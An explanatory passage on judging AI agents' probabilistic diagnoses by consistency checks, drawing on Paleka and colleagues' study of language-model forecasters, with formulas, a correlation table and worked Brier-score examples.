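An evaluator can also compare an agent's verdicts with one another. If exactly one of several causes is right, their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Suppose an agent gives 60 percent to a bad release, 30 percent to an expired certificate and 25 percent to everything else, which adds up to 115 percent. Someone could sell the agent three tickets for 60, 30 and 25 cents, each paying $1 if its cause is right. The seller collects $1.15 and pays out $1 whichever cause is right. Economists call this guaranteed profit arbitrage, and its size measures how inconsistent the agent is.

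This works only if the causes are mutually exclusive. If a slow release and a halved connection limit were both needed for a failure, an agent could assign each a probability of 90 percent without contradiction. The evaluator must therefore also ask about combinations of causes, or specify a rule for choosing one.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, calculate the profit for a trader who bets against a forecaster under a particular market rule. For a question and its opposite, with forecasts *p* and *q*, it is

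−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

The profit is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. Forecasts of 50 and 60 percent give a profit of 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 99 and 11 percent also add to 110 percent, but they give a profit of 0.057 because small errors matter more near certainty.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Once the answers were known, they compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

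| Correlation with Brier loss | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check in the second row did best. For example, if an agent investigating an outage gives a 60 percent chance that the release was to blame, and a 50 percent chance that connections ran out if it was, the check requires it to give a 30 percent chance that both are true. But the last row suggests that much of the overall relationship comes from better models being better at most things. An alternative measure of inconsistency did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. These results are two years old and cover few models, so they are a poor guide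 to how well consistency predicts the accuracy of current agents. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028, which will allow a test over a longer period.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove the arbitrage. The model improved on the consistency checks they had targeted, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy, as measured by Brier score. A small calculation illustrates why the gain in accuracy is limited. Suppose an agent gives 60 percent to "the release was to blame" and 50 percent to "it was not", and the evaluator changes these to 55 and 45. The sum of the two Brier losses falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the release was to blame, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it wasn't. The correction reduces the loss by 0.005 in either case, which is tiny compared with the loss that comes from not knowing the answer.

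A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50 percent to everything. An agent can also be consistent and confidently wrong. Suppose releases cause 30 percent of a company's outages. One agent always gives 90 percent to the release and 10 percent to other causes. These add up to 100 percent, so it passes the check, but its average Brier loss on the release is 0.57. Another always gives 30 percent to the release and 75 percent to other causes. These add up to 105 percent, so it fails the check, but its average loss on the release is only 0.21. Any consistent set of probabilities would be right for some possible company, so passing the check doesn't show that they are right for this one.

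If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, at least one of them must be wrong. Engineers can detect this without knowing the outcome or consulting a second agent that might share the mistake. If they can investigate only a few old outages, they could reasonably start with those on which the agent contradicted itself.
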